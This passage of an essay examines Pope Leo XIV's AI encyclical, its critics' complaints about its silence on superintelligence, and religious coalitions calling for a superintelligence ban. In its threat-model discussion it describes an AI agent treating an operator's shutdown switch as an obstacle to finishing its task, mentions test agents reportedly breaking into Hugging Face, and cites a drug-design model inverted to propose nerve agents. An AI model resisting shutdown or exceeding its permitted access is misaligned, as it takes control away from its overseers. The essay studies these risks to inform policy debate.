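Paragraph 45 of the same note is closer to what safety researchers fear. The Vatican wrote there that as AI models learn more independently, people's ability to keep control of them "may effectively diminish". But it also wrote that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them", which safety researchers doubt. These passages are short, and the Vatican proposed nothing specifically for AGI. Leo therefore dropped a subject that Francis's officials had mentioned but hardly developed.

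### The complaints

In Transformer, Shakeel Hashim compared the two documents and concluded that the Vatican "has done better before". Much of the encyclical, with its concern for biased algorithms, water use and control of data, reminded him of a 2022 paper on AI ethics. He accepted that these are real problems but could not see why they should dominate a major document in 2026. He also noted that Paolo Benanti, the Franciscan who presented the Hiroshima Addendum, had called for oversight of superintelligence in the same publication.

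Häggström called the omission of superintelligence "bizarre" in such a wide-ranging text. He thought it would suggest to readers that the risk of AI wiping out humanity is too remote to take seriously. He still welcomed much of the encyclical and hoped the Church would join a broad alliance against reckless AI companies.

In *RTMH*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Leo does not grasp what AI could become and so deals only with "relatively mundane" dangers. Mowshowitz also quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who wanted the Church to consider what people should do "as we are eclipsed as the smartest entities on the planet". Ball did not want the Pope to say that AI has feelings or a soul.

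Some Christians have made similar complaints. The Lutheran Witness' *The Pope Underestimates AI* (2026) argues that AI is more of a revolution than Leo seems to realise, and that he says more about humanity than about what AI might do to it. Levin, in *Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical*, is much friendlier and calls the encyclical wise and practical, but he finds its silence about AGI and catastrophic risk "notable" after *Antiqua et Nova*. He wants another encyclical on these questions, if possible before AGI arrives.

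### The argument critics find in paragraph 99

Leo does not explain the omission, so his critics have had to guess why. Häggström and Mowshowitz both point to paragraph 99, where Leo distinguishes AI from human intelligence. He writes that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence" and "do not understand what they produce". He says they have no body or conscience and feel neither joy nor pain. In his account, they learn by adapting statistically to data and feedback, without the inner growth of a person who makes mistakes and is forgiven.

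The critics suspect that an argument like this lies behind the paragraph:

1. AI systems imitate intelligence without understanding anything.
2. Only something that understands could rival humanity.
3. AI therefore cannot rival humanity, and the danger comes only from the people who use it.

Leo states only the first of the three steps, and he even concedes that AI systems often surpass people in speed and computing capacity. Häggström says only that someone who denies that AI is intelligent "may" be close to the conclusion. Mowshowitz, less carefully, reads Leo as implying that AI will always be a mere tool.

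Denying that AI thinks is unlikely to be the whole reason the 2026 encyclical leaves out superintelligence. The Vatican's 2025 document *Antiqua et Nova* also said that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, yet it mentioned superintelligence and shrinking human control. In September 2026, Leo told reporters that people must make sure AI never reaches a point where it could destroy humanity, and he did not need to retract paragraph 99 to say so.

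Levin's worry is more modest and harder to answer. He thinks Leo is right in the narrow theological sense that he probably intends. But an ordinary reader who is told that AI cannot understand will probably infer that it also cannot do the dangerous things that would require deep understanding in a human. Leo may lead millions of people to that conclusion even if he believes only that AI cannot understand.

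### Danger without understanding

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion. It examined about 200 million positions a second and chose moves that led to better ones. It did this without understanding what a game was or that Kasparov hated losing. A computer can therefore beat a person at chess even if everything in paragraph 99 is true.

A more worrying case involves a program for designing medicines, which normally penalised molecules that were likely to be toxic. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug company described what happened when they made it reward those molecules instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and new compounds that it predicted would be even deadlier. The researchers made none of them. Someone with a good laboratory could have used the list to commit murder,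 even though nobody thinks the program understood what poison does to people.

These examples separate capability from understanding. Capability is what a system can get done. Understanding, as Leo uses the word, is a kind of wisdom that people gain through their bodies, relationships and mistakes. A person normally needs some understanding to become very capable, so we tend to treat skill as a sign of understanding, but it is an unreliable sign in machines.

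The argument that people could lose control of AI requires a system to be capable and to have a goal, but only in the thin sense that it keeps choosing actions that lead to some result and changes its approach when blocked. Suppose an AI agent has instructions to finish a long calculation, and its operators decide to switch it off early. If the agent has learned to get around obstacles, it may treat the switch as another obstacle, even if it doesn't fear death or know what death is.

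A defender of Leo could reply that some kinds of power require real understanding. To govern a country or deceive thousands of people for years, a system would have to know what people care about, and one that only imitated understanding would eventually make an absurd mistake that gave it away. This might be true, but it is a prediction about how good imitation can get. A system whose imitation was never detected would have as much power as one that really understood. Leo also accepts in paragraph 100 that simulated affection can weaken a person's desire for human company, so he already believes that a machine without understanding can have power over people.

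Lack of understanding could even make an AI system more dangerous. A very capable person may hold back from doing something terrible out of conscience or pity. Leo writes in paragraph 99 that AI systems have neither a conscience nor any inner knowledge of love. He could have opened a warning about superintelligence with that paragraph, since it gives a good reason not to build a system that nobody can stop.

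### Whether paragraphs 98 and 99 conflict

In the preceding paragraph, Leo writes that current AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built". Developers create a framework within which the intelligence "grows" rather than designing every detail, and much of what happens inside it remains unknown, even to them. He also warns that any statement about AI may soon be out of date.

The critics admire this paragraph. Levin calls the fact it states the most important one for anyone to understand about AI, and thinks most of the risk follows from it, because training can produce goals and abilities that the developers never intended. This claim is nearly the same as the second premise of the argument about losing control. Leo draws a gentler conclusion, asking for more scientific research and for "moral and spiritual discernment".

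It seems odd to be so sure of what these systems lack if nobody knows how they work inside. Häggström sees "some tension" between the two paragraphs, though perhaps not a full contradiction. Whether they conflict depends on which of Leo's denials one considers.

Anyone can see that a chatbot has no body. It is harder to tell whether it feels joy or pain, but Leo does not need to know how it works to be confident that it feels neither. Catholics believe that God creates each human soul directly. Someone who believes this, and who thinks that a person's inner life depends on a soul, can be sure that a chatbot does not grieve. Häggström disagrees, but calls the position coherent.

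He has less patience with secular writers who deny that AI is intelligent because it is "just predicting the next word". He answers that a brain is just atoms bumping into one another, and intelligence emerges from it anyway. Leo can reject that comparison by appealing to the soul, which most secular writers cannot do. Ball thought Leo had borrowed his view from Western academics, but the journalist Matthew Yglesias replied that the Catholic Church had probably held it before they did.

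The two paragraphs could conflict over the claim that AI systems "do not understand what they produce." If "understand" means having a working internal model of a subject, the claim is about what goes on inside the system, which Leo has just told readers is unknown. If it means having the wisdom that comes from living among other people, there is no conflict. Leo's reasoning fits the second meaning, since he says that AI lacks the "affective, relational and spiritual perspective" through which people grow wise. This more charitable reading is probably correct, although he could have prevented much of the argument by adding one more sentence.

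Readers also disagree about whether paragraph 99 is meant to cover future AI. Mowshowitz thinks Leo has permanently ruled out AI being a mind. A Catholic reviewer, in First Things' *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?*, agrees that the paragraph holds "in all times and places" and is delighted with it. Levin notes that Leo does not directly address whether future systems could have experiences. Levin's reading fits the text best, because Leo writes in the present tense, immediately after warning that statements about AI quickly become outdated. The Vatican had explicitly extended its earlier denial to "a future AGI".

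### What Olah said at the launch

Chris Olah leads a team at Anthropic that studies the inside of AI models. At the Vatican's launch of the encyclical, he agreed with Leo that developers grow these systems, which remain mysterious even to the people who train them. He said his team keeps finding structures that resemble results from human neuroscience, "evidence of introspection", and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He added, "I don't know what that means".

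A state inside a model mirrors fear "functionally" if it has the effects that fear has in an animal, such as making the model avoid something, whether or not the model feels anything. Introspection can have a similarly modest meaning. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, planted the pattern for a particular idea in a model's internal activity and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. The best models correctly identified the planted idea about 20% of the time. This is some evidence that a model can report on its own internal states, though not reliably, and it does not settle whether the model is conscious.

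Ball thought Olah had flatly contradicted paragraph 99. Mowshowitz believes Leo is wrong about AI minds, but he rightly saw no necessary contradiction, because a state can work like joy without anyone feeling joyful. A reviewer in UnHerd, a British opinion magazine, wished that reading the encyclical had embarrassed Olah into cutting his remark about introspection. That is unfair to Olah, since an experiment like Lindsey's can find a kind of introspection without finding a soul.

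For anyone worried about losing control of AI, a state inside a model that makes it avoid being shut down is a problem even if the model feels nothing. Olah did not draw this conclusion in his Vatican speech. He asked the Church to think about the global poor, human flourishing and the nature of AI models, and like Leo he did not mention superintelligence or extinction. Since a researcher from a company that openly fears both left them out, Leo's silence is weaker evidence that he dismisses them than his critics suppose.

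### Genre, authority and drafting

Carlo Martinucci, a Roman Catholic whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks critics expected the wrong sort of document. In his view, *Magnifica Humanitas* is about Catholic social doctrine in a time shaped by AI, rather than about AI. Jamie O'Brien made the same point in an Australian Catholic newspaper, under a headline describing the encyclical as "not just about AI". Martinucci is not defending Leo out of complacency, since he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%.

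The genre of Catholic social teaching explains why Leo spends so long on labour and so little on engineering, but it has always had room for threats to survival, so he could have included a page on superintelligence. John XXIII wrote about the fear of nuclear war in *Pacem in Terris*, his encyclical on peace, which he published six months after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Leo also discusses nuclear weapons in his own encyclical.

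A better explanation is that popes write encyclicals to last, and a forecast about AGI could look foolish in ten years. Levin thinks Leo was reluctant to discuss risks that depend on what AI can do, such as helping to create pandemic viruses, because he knew how fast the technology changes. Threats to dignity depend much less on what AI can do, so a teaching about human worth should still make sense in a hundred years. For example, a bank that refuses to listen to a customer wrongs her however good its software is.

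This would also explain why the encyclical differs from *Antiqua et Nova*, a note by Vatican departments. The Jesuit writer Antonio Spadaro described the move from a note to an encyclical as a leap in authority. Officials can report what "some" researchers hope or fear, and another office can update the report a few years later, but a pope has more reason to leave out anything he might have to take back.

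But Leo did not apply this caution consistently. He wrote about the pay of data labellers and the water and energy that AI consumes, and those details will become outdated too. He could also have avoided forecasting by writing conditionally that if anyone can build a system that people cannot correct, they must not build it. That would be true whether AGI arrives in two years or never. He came close to saying this in October 2026, when he preferred a reliable system to a more powerful one that people cannot control.

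Other critics blame the people who helped Leo write. One commenter quoted by Mowshowitz imagined kind but "cloistered" Catholic officials who do not take AGI seriously. This is a guess, and Vatican officials had included AGI in the 2025 note. Häggström also believes that AI generated large parts of the encyclical, citing analyses by Daniel Filan and a writer called Linch, who suspects Anthropic's Claude. Even if they are right, AI authorship would not explain the omission, because chatbots will write about superintelligence when asked and Leo is responsible for the text he signed.

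### The charge that extinction talk is publicity

The reviewer in UnHerd praised Leo as "no doomer" and gave "criti-hype" as a reason to distrust doomers. The technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined the word in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its product and turns them into warnings. The reviewer applies it to AI executives who worry in public that their own products will take everyone's job and lead to tyranny by robots. A chief executive who says his software might overpower humanity is also telling investors that it is extraordinarily powerful.

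The warnings could help companies in other ways. A politician thinking about extinction in 2040 may spend less time on data labellers who are underpaid today. Large companies might also welcome complicated safety rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 extinction statement and went on building more powerful systems, which is some evidence for the suspicion.

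However, marketing does not explain the warnings in general. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Joe Benton left Anthropic in 2026 to hold AI companies to account. Neither was trying to sell his former employer's products. Companies in other industries have mostly hidden the dangers of what they sell, as tobacco companies did for decades, because frightening the public invites lawsuits and regulation. A warning can also be true even if it helps sell the product, as when a car is described as dangerously fast.

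It is also doubtful that leaving out superintelligence hurts AI companies. A reader commenting on Hashim's article in Transformer asked whether the head of an AI company would rather receive an encyclical about data and water or one demanding independent tests before any leading model is released. The contrast is a little unfair, since Leo does call for "rigorous evaluation", independent oversight and sometimes a slower pace. But the reader is right that a company can more easily promise to save water than agree to let an outsider block the release of its best product.

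Pope Leo shared a stage with a co-founder of Anthropic, so avoiding publicity for AI companies is unlikely to have been his main concern. UnHerd's reviewer does not claim that he left out superintelligence to avoid promoting them.

### The case for leaving it out

The Contrarian's *The Pope Is Not Impressed by Your Bots* praises the encyclical for avoiding both "apocalyptic doomerism" and "utopian technobabble". There is a serious argument that forecasting AI is not a pope's job, since Leo has no special knowledge of how fast it will improve. Another reader of Hashim's article noted that nobody knows whether progress will continue or level off, and that warnings that seem exaggerated could backfire. If Leo had predicted catastrophe and nothing had happened, people might have trusted him less when he spoke about the children who crush rock for computer chips. Those children also have far fewer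 advocates than the cause of preventing extinction, which has institutes, donors and famous scientists.

Defenders can add that much of what Leo asks for would be useful whatever AI becomes. He wants clear responsibility for every system, an end to the race for dominance, and politics "capable of slowing things down". PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, welcomed the encyclical despite the omission.

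Leo also has an answer to Ball, although he does not present it as one. Ball asks what people should do when they are no longer the smartest beings on Earth, and also what they are then worth. If nobody's worth depends on ability, people would lose none of it by being less intelligent than machines. This may be the most important thing anyone could say to a mathematician whose life's work a machine can repeat in an afternoon. But it doesn't explain how to stop the machine if it becomes dangerous, so it answers only part of Ball's question.

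Ball ended one of his complaints with "and yet it moves", the words Galileo is supposed to have muttered after the Church made him deny that the Earth moves. A defender could draw the opposite lesson, that the Church went wrong by ruling on a scientific question and a pope should therefore leave forecasts about AI to scientists. This is a good argument for saying little about AGI, but it also counts against paragraph 99 wherever Leo sounds certain about something that researchers like Olah are still investigating.

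### Catholics who wanted a harder text

The reviewer in First Things, a conservative religious magazine, accepts paragraph 99 but objects to paragraph 100, where Leo allows that a chatbot's imitation of friendship or love can be "at times genuinely helpful". The reviewer calls this "incredibly damaging" because people have formed attachments to chatbots that ended in psychosis or suicide. This criticism seems too harsh, since Leo then warns in the same paragraph about the illusion of a relationship.

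The review also offers two explanations for what Leo missed. One is that his drafters relied on an old pattern of oppressors and victims, which led them to underpaid workers and biased data and away from newer evils. The other is the "synodal" approach that Francis encouraged, in which the Church meets problems through patient listening and dialogue. The reviewer argues that AI companies move too quickly for this kind of dialogue to keep up, and that they are happy to have the Pope's embrace in the meantime. The second explanation is stronger, because a ten-year conversation is a poor way to govern a technology that changes every few months. However, Leo asks for laws and oversight as well as dialogue.

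UnHerd's reviewer wanted more philosophy in the encyclical. Catholic thinkers have long held that the human intellect grasps what things are, while a machine only combines pieces of data. The reviewer found Leo too brief and vague on this to influence the debate about AI consciousness. *Antiqua et Nova*, an earlier Vatican document, gives a fuller account, using Thomas Aquinas's distinction between intellect, which grasps a truth inwardly, and reason, which works towards it step by step. Including more of this account would have made paragraph 99 clearer, but it would not have made anyone safer, because a machine that only works step by step can still work faster than the people trying to stop it.

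The reviewer in First Things sees this danger, at least in persuasion. The reviewer argues that humanity's biggest challenge with AI is a digital "other" that is not sentient as people are but can manipulate them better than any human could. This is a fear of superhuman capability, though the reviewer, a Catholic, thinks AI will only ever mimic what is human.

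## Religious leaders who warn of superintelligence

Some religious leaders warned about superintelligence by name a year before Leo XIV published an encyclical that does not mention it. Most of these leaders are Christians, and many have worked with AI safety organisations. A Franciscan priest drafted one of the main texts with a group that included leading computer scientists, so the division between dignity and extinction framings does not exactly match the division between believers and safety researchers.

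### The evangelical letter to President Trump

Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, the evangelical pastors who led the letter of 21 May 2025, knew how to appeal to Donald Trump. Rodriguez had spoken at his first inauguration. Moore, who founded a public relations firm, had served on the evangelical board of his first campaign, according to Perrigo. They called Trump "the AI President" and told him that he led the world "by Divine Providence".

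Their main request was that Trump convene an advisory council, or give the task to an existing one, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. The council would involve people of faith, ethicists and others whose main motive was not commercial. They did not ask for a law or a pause, and they favored "accelerating responsibly" over slowing the AI revolution.

In their best-known sentence, Moore and Rodriguez reject smarter-than-human machines that nobody can control. This fits awkwardly with their claim that America had to win the AI race, because the leading American companies are racing to build machines of that kind. Moore and Rodriguez could answer that America should win a different race, for tools that cure diseases, but they did not say who would decide which systems count as tools, or how.

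In their letter, the pastors quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility that AI will end the world. In the version on the Future of Life Institute's website, Altman regards that outcome as plausible, "but along the way, we'll see lots of great companies". This understates his actual remark, from 2015. *Pope's call to tame AI sets tone for Christian leaders* (Barfield, 2025) quotes him as saying that AI "will most likely lead to the end of the world".

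The letter expresses a concern for dignity without using the word. Moore and Rodriguez wrote that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world where work is no longer necessary. This is doubtful, since many believers hope for a paradise where nobody toils. They raise both lost work and the end of the world in their short letter without explaining how the two are connected. Moore did better when he spoke to Barfield, objecting to people who "assume for themselves godlike powers, to make decisions for the rest of us". On that view, AI executives wrong everyone else by denying them a say, whether the executives are risking people's jobs or their lives.

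According to Fox News, 18 pastors and faith leaders signed at first. The Institute's website later listed 32 names. They included a Latter-day Saint, a retired Church of England vicar and the president of the American Association of Christian Counselors, but no Catholic bishops.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group, the Alliance for Secure AI, soon made a Catholic version of the case in RealClearReligion. He and his co-author, Luka Ladan, started from the image of God in Genesis and argued that people must not cede control to AI "bit by bit, job by job". They thought AI could take control suddenly if it became sentient, although a machine would not need to be sentient to do that. They also asked Leo for an encyclical on AI. He issued one a year later, but it did not include their warning about AI taking control.

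### Scientists appeal to the Pope

In September 2025 the Vatican sponsored the World Meeting on Human Fraternity, a weekend of discussions among Nobel laureates, scientists and celebrities (Religion News Service, *Pope Leo urges 'covenant of humanity'*, 2025). Paolo Benanti, the Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, coordinated a working group there. *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025) lists the group's 18 members, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the musician will.i.am, and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. The group addressed its appeal to Leo XIV and to "all Global Leaders", so here mostly scientists were asking a religious leader to act.

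The appeal *Fraternity in the age of AI* contains eleven principles, the first of which is about human life and dignity. The second is that "building uncontrollable systems or over-delegating decisions is morally unacceptable" and that the law must forbid it. This covers both meanings of human control, since it requires people to be able to stop AI systems and to keep making the important decisions themselves.

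The drafters then applied the principle to superintelligence, saying that nobody should be allowed to develop it until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this will be done safely and controllably, and "clear and broad public consent". They asked for a binding treaty with red lines (things nobody may do with AI) and an independent institution with the power to enforce them. Other principles deal with monopolies, surveillance, energy use and life-or-death decisions in war, medicine and the courts. The drafters referred to "catastrophic effects on humans and society" but never mentioned extinction, although several of them had warned about it elsewhere.

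### Benanti's argument

Benanti, in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, uses much of the same material but supplies the reasoning. He begins with the difference between human intelligence and computation. He regards wisdom and moral judgement as qualities of the soul that no algorithm can acquire. He argues that a machine therefore has no right to rule people, however capable it becomes, and must remain a tool. He warns that if people build systems they cannot control, or hand over too many important decisions, they will set up "a new, lifeless authority".

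Benanti concludes that superintelligence needs oversight, verified scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and public consent. He wants binding treaties and red lines, enforced by independent oversight. He argues that only a human being should decide to take a life or deprive someone of liberty, and that developers should not be able to excuse themselves by saying that nobody understands how their systems work. He also thinks people should have a right to live free of AI.

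Leo's critics feared that people would stop worrying about AI if they read that it cannot understand anything. Benanti shows that the same belief can be a reason to worry more, because a machine without wisdom would be a worse ruler the more powerful it became.

Benanti had sounded calmer that May, when he told Barfield that people could weaponise any technology, "from the hammer" up to nuclear power. In his essay, he takes much more seriously the possibility that a machine might become a master, which is a different danger from people misusing a tool.

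A reader commenting on the essay agreed with its spirit but warned against using the soul to argue that AI's abilities are limited. Even if people have souls and machines do not, nobody knows which abilities require one. Benanti mostly avoids this mistake, since he wants safeguards against superintelligence rather than claiming that it will never arrive.

Other readers objected to Benanti's claim that AI systems must never have rights. If a future system could suffer, a rule that machines must always remain servants would permit great cruelty. He thinks computers probably can't produce subjective experience, but a belief that is only probable is a weak basis for a permanent rule. He could drop the rule and keep his argument about safety, because people may need to be able to switch a system off even if they also have a duty not to torment it.

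### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published its own statement, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, and its two conditions for lifting the ban were almost identical to those in the September appeal, which Tegmark had helped to draft. The preamble lists "dignity" among the things people might lose, between civil liberties and control, and the list ends with "even potential human extinction".

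Almost 65,000 people signed that month, according to the Future of Life Institute. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names three religious signatories: Benanti, Johnnie Moore, and Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Moore repeated the best-known sentence from the letter to Trump and added that creating superintelligent machines would be unnecessary and "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Five months earlier, he had asked only for an advisory council.

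Kim used gentler language, saying that a careless race could undermine AI's potential to relieve suffering and that people should not rush to build things "we cannot control". He, Moore and Russell all supported the same ban, but in the remarks that Hardin quotes, only Russell, a scientist, mentioned extinction. Russell said that developers themselves see a significant chance of it.

The next day Moore and Kim were among the signatories of a joint Christian and Jewish statement in Rome. Christian Daily also lists Rabbi David Bashevkin and Micah Goodman of the Shalom Hartman Institute, a Jewish research centre. According to the abstract of the Rome Summit on AI Ethics' *Joint Statement on AI Ethics* (2025), governments, businesses and people of faith should advance human dignity by keeping AI safe and under responsible human control. Dignity is the purpose of control here, whereas the day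 before it was one of several possible losses, but Moore and Kim evidently saw no conflict between the two.

### Wider coalitions in 2026

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) repeats the call for a ban on superintelligence, with the same two conditions. It also calls for off-switches and a ban on systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown. Separate principles are meant to protect children, families and faith communities from AI meant to replace human relationships. Its supporters included Moore, Kim, Rabbi Geoff Mitelman, the Jewish scholar David Zvi Kalman, the Catholic bioethicist Father Michael Baggot, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association and the Buddhism & AI Initiative.

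The declaration answers the worry about mistreating machines better than Benanti does. It opposes legal personhood for AI, but also says that developers should not design systems that would deserve it. If developers avoid building machines that can suffer, nobody will have to choose between a machine's welfare and human control. However, nobody yet knows how to tell whether a machine can suffer.

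In July the Vatican hosted about 200 people at the papal gardens in Castel Gandolfo, where they adopted the Rome Declaration. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) counts 30 Nobel laureates and around 20 leading AI researchers among them, and the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* mentions religious leaders from several faiths. In the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), the participants opposed fully automated "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems make themselves more capable, unless people can monitor and halt it. They ended by declaring that "our survival and the survival of future generations are at stake". The word "dignity" does not appear, although the organisers presented the meeting as an outcome of Leo's encyclical.

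Non-Christian leaders have mostly joined coalitions or spoken about AI more broadly. Hardin names no Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist signatory of the October statement, though the full list is much longer than his. In Nigeria, the Christian Council and Jama'atu Nasril Islam, a Muslim umbrella organisation, agreed in November 2024 that religious leaders should lead in steering AI in their country. A Muslim essay on the Future of Life Institute's website calls for individuals and whole communities to remain able to refuse AI. The essay's concern here is freedom rather than survival, but a community that could actually refuse AI could also refuse a dangerous system.

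Many Christians remain unconvinced by such warnings. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* collected reactions from British Christian scientists and ministers. John Wyatt considered extinction "overblown" but thought AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems. Gavin Merrifield was cynical about companies that became cautious just as their share prices looked shaky. David Watts called the inevitability of superintelligence a myth and added that superintelligent robots would probably split into factions and threaten to destroy one another.

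American evangelicals disagree about what sort of danger AI is. In *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, Russell Moore (2026) takes AI executives' fears of losing control seriously. Higgins (2026) reports in *AI Has a God Problem* that Joseph Hutchinson, a South Carolina pastor, told his congregation that "AI wants to be God" and connected AI with the Book of Revelation. Hutchinson's warning is about idolatry and the end times, so it gives engineers little to act on.

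### How safety organisations look for religious partners

The Future of Life Institute has done the most to bring religious leaders into this debate. Its *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* gives representation as the main reason, since about 84% of the world's people follow a traditional religion but a small, mostly secular group makes the important decisions about AI. The Institute also values religions' strengths, such as organising communities and thinking about the purpose of life.

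Others speak more openly about politics. Chris MacKenzie, of the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says in *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* that faith leaders can influence some members of Congress because those members "are really guided by their faith". Brian Schmidt, a Nobel laureate in physics who attended the July meeting, said he might reach a million people while the Pope could reach two billion.

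The Institute's staff have taken part in events on four continents. In October 2024 Tegmark asked Catholics at the Vatican to draw a clear line between useful tools and a "digital god" that people could lose control of. In July 2025 the Institute helped run a meeting of 25 African bishops and archbishops in Nairobi. That September, Chinmay Pandya, the Hindu leader who had written for the Institute's website, hosted Russell and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn in Haridwar, a holy city on the Ganges. The Institute also supported a project to train pastors and imams, announced in the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025). The project began with evangelical churches in southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle.

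The largest part of the programme is a round of grants. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects* offered up to $1.5 million in total, in grants of $30,000 to $300,000, and the Institute planned to choose the winners in May 2026. It lists 16 projects, so the average grant would be at most about $94,000. Islamic scholars from the Middle East and North Africa will write a declaration on AI. A project in India will seek a consensus statement on Hindu and other Indian perspectives, and a network of churches in more than 120 countries will set red lines. Other projects will teach Reform rabbis about AI or pastors about the dangers of AI companions. Recipients may not spend the money on lobbying.

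### Whether the money steers the message

Donors can change what religious leaders talk about without telling them what to say. The Institute required applicants to propose red lines, cited the letter to Trump and the September appeal as examples, and wrote that the lines should "above all" prevent uncontrollable systems. An imam who cared most about underpaid data workers could still apply, but he might reasonably think that mentioning superintelligence would improve his chances. If he then preached about superintelligence, he would have less time to preach about data workers.

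There are other reasons for suspicion. The Future of Life Institute's head of religious work moderated a panel with Moore and Tegmark at the event where Moore launched the letter to Trump. The September appeal, the October statement, the March declaration and Benanti's essay all contain the same two conditions for lifting a ban on superintelligence. Benanti published the essay in Transformer, which has disclosed that the Institute is a donor to its publisher. The Institute's *Request for Proposals, Religious Projects* shows that a website serving the effective altruism movement, which has funded much AI safety work, listed the religious grants under "Building effective altruism". The website, rather than the Institute, may have chosen that label.

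Supporters of the programme can reply that applicants choose their own red lines, and that many winners work on children, families or companions rather than on extinction. Religious leaders had also raised these fears before the grants existed, as when Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz spoke of an existential danger to humanity in January 2023. The money also has not secured a mention of superintelligence in the most important religious text, Leo's encyclical, even though Tegmark had gone to the Vatican to ask for leadership on it.

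Sharing a demand with a donor also does not mean obeying the donor. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) observed that the safety movement's new allies do not necessarily share its most extreme fears, which suggests that they joined for their own reasons. Similarly, Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025) quotes an organiser of the October 2025 summit in Rome as saying of the atheists who help fund the foundation behind it, "They want what we want." Those funders did not want AI models to be biased against religion.

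AI companies are looking for religious partners too. AP (2026) reported that representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI met faith leaders in New York in spring 2026 to discuss the ethics of AI. Brian Boyd, who works with American faith groups for the Future of Life Institute, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was "some aspect of PR" to the companies' interest. He is probably right, but people could say the same of the institute's interest. If safety groups withdrew, religious leaders would hear mainly from the companies.

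The reply answers the charge that the Institute tells believers what to say, but it is less convincing on the concern about selection. Without changing anyone's mind, a donor can pay for conferences held by pastors who already agree with it, making them seem more typical of their churches than they are. The best remedy is disclosure. The Islamic declaration, for example, will be more credible if it states on the first page who paid for it.

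Some people in the safety community dislike tailored appeals for a more practical reason. In a discussion of *A website you can share with Christians to get them on board*, one commenter warned that linking AI to Revelation can sound like "the seed of a cult", and that many evangelicals have learned to distrust such arguments. The commenter still saw room for real conversations about how AI might affect religious people.

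### Which framing carries the argument

The texts combine the two framings in different proportions:

| Text | Names dignity | Names extinction or survival | Request about the most advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Trump, Future of Life Institute website | No | Yes, by quoting Altman | Do not build machines nobody can control |
| *Fraternity in the age of AI* | Yes | No | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public consent |
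| October statement, Future of Life Institute | Yes, in a list | Yes, in the same list | The same |
| Essay by Benanti | Yes | No | The same, with treaties and red lines |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Yes | No, but mentions "replacing humanity itself" | The same, with off-switches |
| Rome Declaration, Global Nobel Laureates Assembly | No | Yes | A coordinated slowdown, and no automated self-improvement that people cannot halt |

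Imagining that the danger has gone is a better test of which idea an argument depends on than counting words. If scientists agreed that they could build a superintelligence safely, and most of the public wanted it, the ban in the October statement would end. The statement's argument therefore depends on control and consent, and deleting the word "dignity" would not change what it asks for.

Benanti says that AI must never become a master. His argument rests on dignity, but he borrows his conditions from people who worry about control, and a safe and popular machine could meet those conditions and still govern people's lives. He needs a further condition, that people go on making the important decisions themselves. The September appeal comes close to providing one with its ban on over-delegating.

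Appeals to human dignity can strengthen the case for AI safety by giving a reason to preserve humanity. In *God, Humanity and AI*, Jones (2025), who leads the Future of Life Institute's work with religions, asks why anyone who rejects the belief that humans are made in the image of God should "prioritise humans at all". Secular people have answers, such as that human beings love their children and do not want to die. But Jones also mentions the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who is open to a "successor species" taking humanity's place. Someone with that view could accept every estimate of extinction risk and still see no reason to stop developing AI. To persuade them, a safety researcher would have to argue that humanity is worth preserving even if something more intelligent exists.

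## Whether the two framings lead to the same policies

The religious leaders who signed the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025 asked for a ban on developing superintelligence. Leo XIV did not ask for a ban in his encyclical seven months later, but journalists and campaigners have read the encyclical as a call to slow AI down.

### What Leo wants to slow down

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo defends "at times, a slower pace in adopting AI" (paragraph 106) and wants politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating" (paragraph 107). He also writes that regulating AI is not enough and that "it must be disarmed" (paragraph 110).

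AI adoption and AI development can be slowed separately. A hospital could wait two years to buy a program that reads scans while the program's makers went on training more powerful models, or it could install the existing program next week even if the makers stopped training. Slower adoption protects patients whose scans a bad program might misread. It does much less to prevent loss of control, because a system can cause harm before any customer has it. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face.

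Paragraph 107 is broader, since "things" could include the training of new models. But Leo asks there for governments to be able to slow AI down and leaves them to decide when, without calling for a halt.

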